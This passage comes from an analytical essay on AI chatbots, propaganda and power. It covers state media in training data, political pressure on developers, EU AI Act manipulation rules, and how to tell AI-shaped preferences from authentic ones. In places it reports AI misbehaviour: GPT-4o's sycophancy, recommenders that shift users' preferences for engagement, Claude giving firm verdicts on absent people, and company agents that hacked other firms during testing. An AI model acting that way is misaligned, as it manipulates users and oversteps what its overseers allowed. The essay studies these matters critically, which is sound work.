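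They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages from articles that the Chinese government had scripted or distributed through an official study app. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64 per cent) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

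Companies do not publish the text they use to train commercial models, so Waight and colleagues gave several of these models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the web.

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an openly available model, on additional Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news on similar subjects from similar dates, and a third on ordinary web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other texts had weaker effects. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the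 original model answered that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance. When another language model judged the answers to questions about China, the figures were 84.0 per cent for answers from GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for those from Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results.

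The pattern also appeared in 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. When the researchers repeated this test on newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, close to the strongest possible value of −1.

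The Llama experiment is good evidence that state text can cause the slant. The tests of commercial models cannot prove that state text caused theirs, because Chinese writers may write more favorably about China for other reasons, including patriotism. English is not a neutral baseline. If Herman and Chomsky are right, English-language news has passed through its own filters, which a comparison with English would not reveal. The pattern across countries still held with Chinese or Spanish as the comparison language, so it does not depend on a peculiarity of English.

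State media in training data is the best-documented filter. It can lead OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to favour the Chinese government without anyone ordering or intending it. The influence may be greater in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

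Developers can filter state propaganda out of a model's training text, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for Russian propaganda. The model's developers argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so Russian web pages do not show what Russians would otherwise write. Their argument is reasonable, but filtering makes the developers responsible for deciding what counts as propaganda.

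Licensing deals could also affect which sources language models use. OpenAI has paid publishers such as News Corp and Axel Springer to use their journalism, which may give these firms more influence over answers than publishers without a deal, though evidence that this has happened is lacking.

### Complaints, lawsuits and political pressure

Companies have changed their products after public complaints. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users publicized historically inaccurate examples. In 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol, and under the settlement he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. Officials have also pressed companies about their chatbots' answers. That same year, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from four companies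 after chatbots ranked Donald Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism, though the demand is not evidence that the companies changed those answers.

The American government went further on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers were not to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or could readily see them. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and cited the Gemini images.

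The order applied only to federal purchases, so a company could refuse and still sell to everyone else. But companies are unlikely to train a completely separate model for one customer, and an order that names one side's ideas as dogma gives them a reason to be more careful about those ideas than about others. The order might also have made models more accurate. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to compare models' answers from before and after the order, and include models from developers who don't sell to the government. No such comparison has yet separated the order's effect from that of other changes companies make.

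### Written rules and ruling ideas

Herman later suggested that faith in markets had reinforced anticommunism as the ruling ideology. In a chatbot, shared assumptions could enter through the people who write its rules or rate its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models, in published documents, to be balanced on disputed political questions. Somebody has to decide which questions are disputed, and the rule-writers would probably treat an assumption they all share as settled. This is hard to check because outsiders seldom see raters' detailed instructions or individual judgements.

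China's government sets explicit political requirements for language models. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies need at least 500 test questions that their models should refuse, and the models need to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Companies also need at least 500 questions that models should answer, including some about China's political system, and the models may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. A company therefore can't comply by making its model refuse all political questions.

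*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* tested models from China and elsewhere on questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. In a comparison of nine recent models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. This suggests that a model's answers depend on who made it as well as on the language used.

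*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models from different regions rate political figures, and finds that differences between regions largely match differences between languages. A maker's location affects its training text, the languages it supports and the laws it has to follow, so country averages cannot show which of these explains the differences.

China's rules are strong evidence that a government can control chatbots, but weaker evidence for the propaganda model, which Herman and Chomsky designed for countries without formal censorship.

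### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike newspaper readers, chatbot users can ask for the other side of a story or for criticism of the chatbot's owner. Grok, for example, has named Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation on X. But the ability to ask helps only people who suspect that something is missing. Herman and Chomsky also expected some criticism of the powerful, within limits.

Users can also switch to a competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic promoted Claude as a chatbot without advertisements, so a company can compete by avoiding a filter that affects its rival. Competition offers less protection against the sourcing filter, because competitors train on many of the same web pages. In the tests by Waight and colleagues, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese.

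Other differences make filtering more worrying. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than the readership of any newspaper. Anyone can check a newspaper's old articles in a library, but chatbot conversations are private, companies can change a model without notice, and two people may get different answers to the same question. The writing-assistant experiments showed that people can also absorb a slant without noticing it.

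### A test with matched questions

Chatbots do have one advantage for researchers, who can ask them about any event, repeat the question and change a single detail. A test of the ownership filter could ask the chatbots of two companies, A and B, the same questions about both companies, such as how each has handled users' private data. Judges who cannot see the companies' names would score each answer from 0 for no criticism to 10 for very harsh criticism. Suppose the average scores are these:

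| | Criticism of A | Criticism of B |
|---|---|---|
| A's chatbot | 5 | 7 |
| B's chatbot | 6 | 6 |

A's chatbot is harsher about B, but B may have a worse record. The scores from B's chatbot allow for this, because both chatbots are describing the same two records:

favouritism = (7 − 5) − (6 − 6) = 2 points

When a chatbot starts showing advertisements in a new country, researchers could test whether its answers about the advertised products become more favorable there than in countries still without advertisements. This comparison would miss any change the company made to its model in all countries at once, so researchers should also test chatbots that carry no advertisements.

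To test for government influence, researchers could describe an invented massacre to a language model and change only whether the United States or a rival had armed the killers. All other facts would stay the same, which was not possible when Herman and Chomsky compared news coverage of real murders in El Salvador and Poland. Judges should count omitted facts as well as harsh words in the model's answers, because the filters are supposed to work largely by leaving things out.

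To answer Lang and Lang, researchers should draw the questions at random from a list that people of different politics have compiled. They should also record in advance where powerful people disagree, so that nobody can use such a disagreement as an excuse later. Suppose favouritism varies between questions with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 400 questions, the standard error of the average is

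2 ÷ √400 = 0.1

and the result is uncertain by about 0.2 points either way. If everyone had agreed that favouritism below 0.5 points was too small to matter, an estimate of 0.1 would count against the ownership filter. If the tests of advertising and government influence also found almost nothing, the propaganda model would be a poor description of chatbots. The sourcing filter has already survived a test of this kind, since Waight and colleagues could have found no difference between answers in Chinese and English.

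Comparing chatbots would not reveal a bias they all share. If A's and B's chatbots were equally gentle with AI companies in general, the favouritism score would be zero. To detect such a bias, researchers would have to compare the answers with outside records, such as court judgments, and agree beforehand on which records to trust.

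## Whether shaping that nobody intended counts as power

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, although neither company seems to have intended this. If such answers change what people think, has anyone exercised power over them? Theorists disagree about whether power requires intention, and some doubt that it requires an agent.

### Intended effects

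Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as the production of intended effects. The sociologist Dennis Wrong, in *Power: Its Forms, Bases and Uses* (1979), defined it as some people's capacity to produce "intended and foreseen effects on others". This restriction makes sense because people constantly affect one another without meaning to. If every effect counted, a child who gave his classmates a cold would be exercising power over them. A minister whose speech sets off the riot he was trying to prevent seems to lack power, even though the speech had a large effect.

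But powerful people do much of their harm through side effects. A manager who closes a factory to save money may expect the town to decline without wanting it to. Under Russell's definition, causing that decline is not an exercise of the manager's power. Wrong's definition would exclude it too if it requires effects to be both intended and foreseen.

In *Noumenal power revisited*, the philosopher Rainer Forst (2018) distinguishes exercising power from merely having effects. He considers an official whom people obey out of deference, without him doing anything. If the official knows this and relies on it, he is exercising power. If he is unaware of it, he still has power, and their obedience is an effect of that power, but he is not exercising it. For Forst, knowingly accepting an effect is enough to count as exercising power, even without aiming at that effect.

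For Lukes, an agent can have power that it never uses or whose effects it does not intend, and it can exercise power by failing to act. He counts unintended effects and inaction because we often blame people for harm they neither intended nor actively caused. He does require that the agent could have acted otherwise and that others can hold it responsible for the result.

### Housing in American cities

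The dialogue between Hayward and Lukes takes its title from a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for knocking down his house. The tractor driver blames the bank, but adds that the bank gets its orders from the East. "Maybe there's nobody to shoot," he says.

Their main example is the shortage of decent, affordable homes for poor and black people in older American cities. Some landlords discriminate, and some suburban officials ban blocks of flats. Lukes says these landlords and officials have power because they could act differently. But during the twentieth century many firms and white middle-class families also moved to the suburbs, and the cities lost the taxes they had paid just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the South. No family that moved away controlled this outcome. To the extent that the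 shortage came from many uncoordinated decisions, Lukes attributes it to structure rather than to anyone's power.

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks such constraints should count as power too, because they come from society, fall unequally on different groups and could be changed. For example, American suburbs set their own building rules and spend their taxes on their own residents, which gives homeowners a reason to keep poorer people out, but legislators could change those rules.

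Hayward's history of mortgages shows how an arrangement can shape what people want and outlast the people who made it. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new American housing. Less than 2 per cent of these mortgages went to African Americans. The agency guaranteed loans to white families on condition that they bought in all-white areas, which gave them a financial interest in keeping those areas white. The agency no longer discriminates, but homeowners who only want to protect the value of their houses can still produce much the same pattern of segregation.

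Lukes replies that people can criticise and change an unjust structure without calling it power. He also worries that talking about structures gives powerful people an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal officials said they had been slow to help because the Constitution left the first response to state and local government. A Michigan sheriff sent help even though his governor had asked him to wait. The federal officials were therefore limited partly by their own beliefs, and Lukes wants to be able to ask whether they could have done more.

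Hayward answers that looking only for culpable agents gives people another excuse to change nothing, namely that nobody meant any harm. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people can choose between towns' taxes and services by moving. Hayward imagines a modern follower defending segregated suburbs as the sum of many free choices. She prefers the philosopher Iris Young's idea of political responsibility, under which everyone who contributes to an unjust outcome shares a duty to help change it, even if none of them is to blame.

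Lukes and Hayward are closer than they first appear. Lukes agrees that politicians who could fix the housing problem are responsible for doing so, and therefore powerful, even if they did nothing to cause it. Like Lukes, Forst denies that structures exercise power, but he would ask who benefits from them and who could change them. Lukes's usage seems preferable, because a claim about power should identify somebody who could act differently. But Hayward is right that a researcher who looked only for such people could miss how the homeowners acquired their preferences.

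### Whether an AI system can hold power

In his 2025 preface, published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes attributes power to individual or collective human agents, not to structures, machines or algorithms. He says little else about AI because he thinks nobody can be confident about its effects while it is changing so fast. He observes only that AI gives people who know how to use it power over those who don't.

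Lukes does, however, draw on an argument by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues that large models are a cultural technology, like printing or libraries, which reorganises information people have produced. On this view, models do not develop goals of their own and act on them. He adds that models lack the independent judgement to tell what is moral from what is merely customary.

The comparison with libraries already looks dated because AI models, unlike libraries, can act without orders. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. But Lukes's position rests on responsibility as well as on what models can do, and we hold a guard dog's owner responsible even when the dog acts without orders.

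*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes the opposite view, citing Lukes's book when it calls AI systems "power-wielding entities in their own right". It argues that some systems have become a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. A system qualifies if others have to organise their behaviour around it, have to treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. For example, when a fraud-detection system flags a payment and the bank freezes the account, the bank is responding to another actor's decision. Markets and cultures fail the test because they do not produce decisions that anyone can trace to a single source.

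Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that the law came to treat companies as actors because everyone had to deal with them, not because anyone thought they had minds. They do not claim that AI systems are conscious or morally responsible. The precedent is reasonable, but a company has money that a court can take and directors who can change its policy, and a chatbot has neither. The test is also too easy to pass. A traffic light passes it, because drivers organise their behaviour around the light, obey it and cannot easily avoid it, but the power belongs to the city that sets its timing. Treating AI systems as actors may help regulators notice effects that no person decided on, but it may also let a company blame its model, much as officials blamed "the system" after Hurricane Katrina.

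### Power that nobody uses

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can dominate others without doing anything to them, because domination consists in having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and nothing would stop him. Pettit counts manipulation as interference. In his preface, Lukes quotes Pettit's idea that free people can "look each other in the eye".

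On Pettit's view, a company may dominate its chatbot's users even if it has never altered an answer. Users depend on the company's goodwill if it can change how the chatbot describes a policy and nobody outside the company could detect or prevent the change. Outside inspections, legal penalties and an easy way to switch to a competitor would all reduce the domination. This approach is useful because regulators can examine a company's capacity to interfere without waiting for proof that anyone's preferences have changed.

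But someone who can edit a chatbot's answers can't necessarily change minds. In the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments, the chatbot moved opinion by about one percentage point. The slave knows about the master's power and flatters him to stay safe, so the power affects him even if the master never uses it. A chatbot user who has never thought about who controls the chatbot, though, has no reason to behave differently, so for that user the unused capacity is only a risk.

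### Three cases

Three cases make the differences between these views easier to see. First, suppose a company trains its chatbot to favour a policy that would benefit the company, and users come to support the policy. In the second case, users' ratings gradually train a chatbot to flatter them, as happened with GPT-4o, and users come to expect the same agreement from their friends. The chatbot's maker finds out only later and does nothing. In the third, chatbots from many companies pick up the same political slant from their training text, though no company chose it.

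| View | Company promotes its policy | Flattery, before the maker notices | Flattery, after the maker notices | Slant that nobody chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | The company has power | Nobody does | Nobody does, unless the maker keeps the flattery for its effects | No maker does |
| Forst | The company exercises power | The maker has effects but does not exercise power | The maker exercises power | A maker exercises power only once it knowingly accepts the slant |
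| Lukes | The company has power | The maker has power if it could have prevented the flattery | The maker has power | Makers who could correct their own models have power |
| Hayward | The company has power, within rules that allow this | The rating system and competition for users constrain people | The same, and the maker is also responsible | Shared sources and habits of training constrain people |
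| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | The chatbot may hold power as well as the company | The chatbot may hold power | The chatbot may hold power | Each chatbot may hold power |
| Pettit | The company dominated users even before it acted | The maker dominates users if nothing checks it | The same | Each unchecked maker dominates its own users |

For Lukes, this would be third-dimensional power only if the change was also against users' interests. *The Digital Gorilla* does not discuss these cases, and its test fits the last one badly, because a slant common to many chatbots is much like a culture, which Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not count as an actor.

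For Forst, whether a chatbot's maker exercises power depends most on what it knows. The maker begins to exercise power when it learns that the chatbot flatters users and leaves the flattery in place, even if the chatbot, its users and the effect on them stay the same. If blame also depended on knowledge, companies would have a reason not to test for flattery. Lukes avoids this problem by asking what the maker could have prevented, which includes what it could have found out. Now that OpenAI has published its account of the GPT-4o update, a company that trains on users' ratings can't plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen flattery.

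Who benefits can suggest who has power, but doesn't prove it. A company may earn more from a flattering chatbot without having caused the flattery or known about it. China's government gains when chatbots repeat its scripted news, so asking who benefits points to the government rather than the chatbots' makers. The government presumably wrote that news to influence opinion, so even Russell could say that it has power over chatbot users, provided that it intended to influence opinion in general and not only among newspaper readers.

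Competition makes it harder to say whether a company could have acted otherwise. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of all users, and all five chatbots flatter. If one company removes the flattery and keeps its users, the share of people with a flattering chatbot falls from 100 to 80 per cent. If half of its users leave for rivals, the share falls only to 90 per cent. If they all leave, the share stays at 100 per cent, and the company has lost its business without protecting anyone. In that last case, Lukes would have to say that no single company has power over how many people receive flattery. But the five companies together would have that power, and so would a government that could make a rule for all of them.

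### Objective or effect in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers also have to decide whether intention matters. Hayward notes that the American Supreme Court of the 1950s and 1960s accepted a pattern of discriminatory effects as grounds for a remedy, while later courts required proof of intention. The European Union moved in the opposite direction with its AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and amendments added systems that have that effect without being intended to.

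The result is Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits a practice only if all of these conditions hold:

- somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
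- this causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to

The third condition uses the same baseline as Dahl's definition of power. The fourth partly serves the purpose that real interests serve in Lukes's definition, although it also covers harm to third parties.

The word "purposefully" does not require human intent, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. They apply the ban to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, such as a system that learns manipulative techniques because these earn it better human feedback. They also allow that the objective of distorting people's behaviour may be the system's own, but the law holds the company that provides or uses the system answerable rather than the system itself. The company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its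 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This liability depends partly on what the provider could foresee. If manipulation is "merely incidental", the ban doesn't apply as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and encourages them to exercise too much. If the provider could reasonably have expected some users to follow this advice and suffer, say, a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, it breaks the law even if it meant well. It isn't responsible for harm from causes it could neither control nor foresee, such as events in a user's private life.

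The harm must be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and brief and reversible effects are less likely to count. Open persuasion with accurate information is lawful. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is also lawful in principle, because it is unlikely to cause them significant harm. The article therefore does not forbid manipulation as such, and concerns harmful decisions rather than changed preferences.

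This leaves the company that promotes its own policy largely outside the prohibition. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without doing them significant harm in the Act's sense. The maker of the flattering chatbot is more likely to be in breach, especially if the chatbot encourages someone to do something dangerous after the maker has learned about the problem. An inherited political slant would rarely meet the conditions, since it involves no obvious technique or identifiable injury. The article also does not prohibit an unchecked capacity to manipulate people if significant harm is not reasonably likely. Of the theorists' accounts, Lukes's is closest to the law, because both can apply without intention but still require an agent who could have prevented the harm.

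National authorities enforce the article, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The non-binding guidelines recommend reading the article narrowly because the fines are so high. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had its own powers over general-purpose models. These include fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission names "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that the new rules cover.

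The most prominent enforcement so far has concerned incidents at AI labs (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, described an inquiry by the EU's AI Office into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. That inquiry will not settle how much a chatbot has to impair someone's judgement, or how much harm has to follow, before Article 5(1)(a) applies.

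## How to tell AI-shaped preferences from authentic ones

Applying Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act requires working out what people would have decided without the AI. Even a convincing answer doesn't settle whether the decision, or the preference behind it, is any less their own. A man who learns chess from a chatbot might never have loved the game without it, but few people would call his love of chess inauthentic. A preference is authentic if it is the person's own by some stated test, and the tests philosophers have proposed depend on more than what caused it.

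### Whether the AI caused the preference

Suppose researchers give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a large group, and later find that 30 per cent of the users and 20 per cent of the control group support a certain policy. Luck aside, the chatbot caused the difference of 10 points. So at least one third of the supporters among the users (10 out of every 30) owe their view to the chatbot. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that this calculation gives only a minimum.

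The chatbot may have put some people off the policy while winning others over. Two very different mixtures of people, shown here per 100, would produce the same result:

| What the person would think | If the chatbot puts nobody off | If it puts many people off |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the policy with or without the chatbot | 20 | 0 |
| Supports it only with the chatbot | 10 | 30 |
| Supports it only without the chatbot | 0 | 20 |
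| Never supports it | 70 | 50 |

In both columns, 30 people would support the policy with the chatbot and 20 would support it without. But 10 of the 30 owe their view to the chatbot in one column, and all 30 do in the other. The experiment therefore establishes only a range:

(0.30 − 0.20) ÷ 0.30 = 1/3 ≤ share of supporting users who owe their view to the chatbot ≤ 1

If the chatbot put nobody off, the share would be exactly a third. It is risky to assume that persuasion puts nobody off, since Serbian radio in Croatia and Ohio's ban on teaching German both strengthened the loyalties they opposed.

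Nobody can pick out the individuals who owe their view to the chatbot, because nobody can observe what each would have thought without it. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) examines whether evidence about the steps between cause and effect would help. For a chatbot, this evidence might be a record of whether it mentioned the policy and whether the user accepted its facts. Even under ideal conditions, such evidence may only modestly narrow the range of probabilities that the chatbot caused a user's view. Knowing a user's characteristics, such as age, can sometimes narrow it more. If 15 per cent of users over sixty supported the policy and nobody over sixty in the control group did, all of those older supporters would owe their view to the chatbot.

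A court may only need to find that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a suspected cause to more than double the risk of the outcome. In this example, more than 40 per cent of users would have to support the policy. The rule is cautious because the true probability that the chatbot was the cause can be higher than the minimum. If the cause never prevents the outcome, doubling the risk means the probability is exactly one half, according to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025).

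The share of supporters who owe their view to a chatbot also differs from the persuasion rate that Cantoni and colleagues calculated for Chinese textbooks. If the chatbot in the example put nobody off, its persuasion rate would be 10 out of 80, or 12.5 per cent. The two figures can differ widely. If a chatbot raised support for a fringe view from 1 to 3 per cent, it would have persuaded only about one person in fifty, but two thirds of the view's supporters would owe it to the chatbot.

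All these calculations need a control group of people whom AI has not influenced, and such people are becoming hard to find. More than a billion people use AI, and those who avoid it probably differ from them in other ways. Someone who never opens a chatbot still reads text that chatbots wrote and talks to friends who use them. Suppose only 12 per cent of the control group would have supported the policy without AI, and this indirect influence raised the figure to 20. The experiment would still show an effect of 10 points, but the full effect of AI on the users would be 18 points, and at least 60 per cent of the supporters among them would not have supported the policy without it.

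Researchers could instead ask users to stop using a system. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarised. But someone who stops differs from someone who never started. In the experiment on X, people kept following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed. Comparing users of two chatbots avoids the need for unexposed people but, like the Chinese textbook study, measures only the difference between the two chatbots' effects.

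### Philosophical tests of authenticity

By Harry Frankfurt's test, from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), a preference is a person's own if, on reflection, they want to be moved by it. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wishes it didn't move him to act, while the other is glad of it and would renew it if it faded. The craving belongs to the willing addict in a way that it does not belong to the unwilling one. The test lets people judge their own lives, and it accounts for someone who scrolls through videos every night but wishes they didn't want to.

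Frankfurt thought it made no difference how a person came to endorse a desire. If someone secretly gave a man both a craving and a wish to have it, the man would be a willing addict, and Frankfurt's account would count the craving as his own. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the person really wants any better than the craving does.

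John Christman proposed a historical test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Under this test, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. Their reflection must be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of influences that impair it. Christman later asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after considering its history. The man's implanted craving would probably fail, since most people would be horrified to learn that somebody had done this to them.

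This improves on Frankfurt's test, but people may reject the history of a preference that is plainly theirs. A pianist whose father forced her to practise may hate how she came to love the piano and still love it wholeheartedly. Christman's later version can count her love as authentic if she does not feel alienated from the music itself. The test also requires people to know the history of their preferences. Most users of the biased writing assistants did not notice that their views had moved, and only the company behind a chatbot may know how it trained the model.

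In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams proposed a test for beliefs that justify power. He imagined people who think their society is just because their instructors taught them so, and who trust the instructors because the society gives them authority. They might ask whether they can assess the instructors independently. If they discover that they accept a moral claim only because "somebody's power has brought it about", they have no reason to go on accepting it. A pupil who learned arithmetic from a strict teacher can keep his beliefs because he can check the sums himself.

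Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that this test detects a circular way of forming beliefs, which is not always domination. Some people may accept a state's account of itself because they identify with its rulers, and may identify with the rulers because of how they treat some other group. Their acceptance depends on the state's power and so fails the test, but the state has not coerced them. The objection matters for AI because a person could similarly take a belief from a chatbot without good reason, even though nobody set out to control them.

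The test can also be too easy to pass when applied to AI. It discounts a belief only if power is the sole reason for holding it, and a chatbot that produces dozens of facts in a conversation gives its user many other reasons, even if it selected those facts to mislead. The test is also of little use for judging tastes. If a clerk likes coffee only because his employer never supplied tea, his taste is not a belief that he could find to be unsupported.

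### Why approval is weak evidence

In all three tests, people judge their own attitudes, and the influence in question may have changed the standards they judge by. This difficulty is central to Carroll and colleagues' case of Alice, whose AI assistant soothed her worries about unhealthy food until she was truly satisfied. If she reflects on her diet now, she no longer has the worries that would once have made her object.

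Endorsing a preference on reflection is evidence that a person formed it independently only if people who got it from an AI would be less likely to endorse it. Similarly, workers' silence in a company town is evidence of contentment only if discontented workers would speak up. Suppose 100 people formed a preference independently and another 100 got the same preference from an AI. On reflection, 90 of the first group endorse it. If the AI changed only the second group's tastes, perhaps 30 of them endorse it too, so 90 of the 120 endorsers, or 75 per cent, formed the preference independently. If the AI also changed their standards, perhaps 85 of them endorse it, and the share falls to 90 out of 175, or 51 per cent, which is barely above the 50 per cent an observer would have assumed without knowing who endorsed it.

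Rejection is better evidence, because people would seldom object to an influence that had fully reshaped their standards. But people sometimes regret a choice only because it turned out badly.

Better information can correct people's false beliefs, but an AI may also have influenced how much each fact matters to them. Asking them what they would want if they were better informed may therefore still elicit AI-shaped preferences. Reflecting after a long break from the AI, or with people who do not use it, should help to the extent that the AI's influence fades.

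### Comparing changes with a trusted baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to assess preference changes without relying on the changed person's approval. Designers would list some changes they trust, called safe shifts, and treat any large departure from them as a warning. One candidate is no change from the person's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if a recommender showed items at random, which stands in for how people would develop without a recommender.

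The distance between the actual change and a trusted one is

distance = how well the chosen items suit the person's present preferences − how well they would suit the trusted preferences

added up over time. A system that gives people what they want now, but would have appalled them had they developed normally, gets a high score.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

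| Recommender | Engagement by present preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored best on the usual measure but worst on both trusted ones. By the random-recommendation baseline, its distance was 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58, compared with 0.71 for the version with the penalty. The penalised version's high total is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to maximise that total. It also lost about 30 per cent of the engagement, enough to matter to a company. More encouragingly, a model that inferred preferences from users' choices alone still ranked the versions with and without the penalty in the right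 order.

The simulation shows that the method can work when designers know roughly how preferences lead to choices. Nobody knows this nearly as well about real people, and the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The method also measures how far preferences depart from a baseline, not whether they are authentic. Someone's initial preferences may come from an earlier influence, and the method would flag a good teacher as well as a manipulative feed. Choosing a baseline for a chatbot is even harder, because a chatbot that answered at random would be useless.

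### Rating conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They wanted to know whether a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not authentically their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

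One version of Claude discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and a more capable version rated the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, the rating was "none" if the AI helped people clarify their own values and "severe" if people systematically handed their moral judgement over to it. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

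Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

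People usually invited the influence by asking whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude sometimes answered with a firm verdict on someone it knew only from the user's account, and few users pushed back.

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, partly because these cases were often identified from users' expressions of regret. For example, some people who had sent messages that Claude drafted later said things like "it wasn't me".

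This is good evidence that a thumbs-up does not mean a conversation served its user well. It is weaker evidence that people like being influenced, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who ask for verdicts may be easier to please.

A rater can see in a transcript who asked for a judgement, whether the AI gave one, and whether the user questioned it, but not what the user valued beforehand, what friends had already advised, or what happened afterwards. Suppose a woman describes her partner's behaviour, Claude calls him manipulative and tells her to leave, and she replies that Claude is right. The same transcript could result whether she had decided to leave weeks ago and wanted encouragement, or had abandoned her own belief that couples should work through their difficulties.

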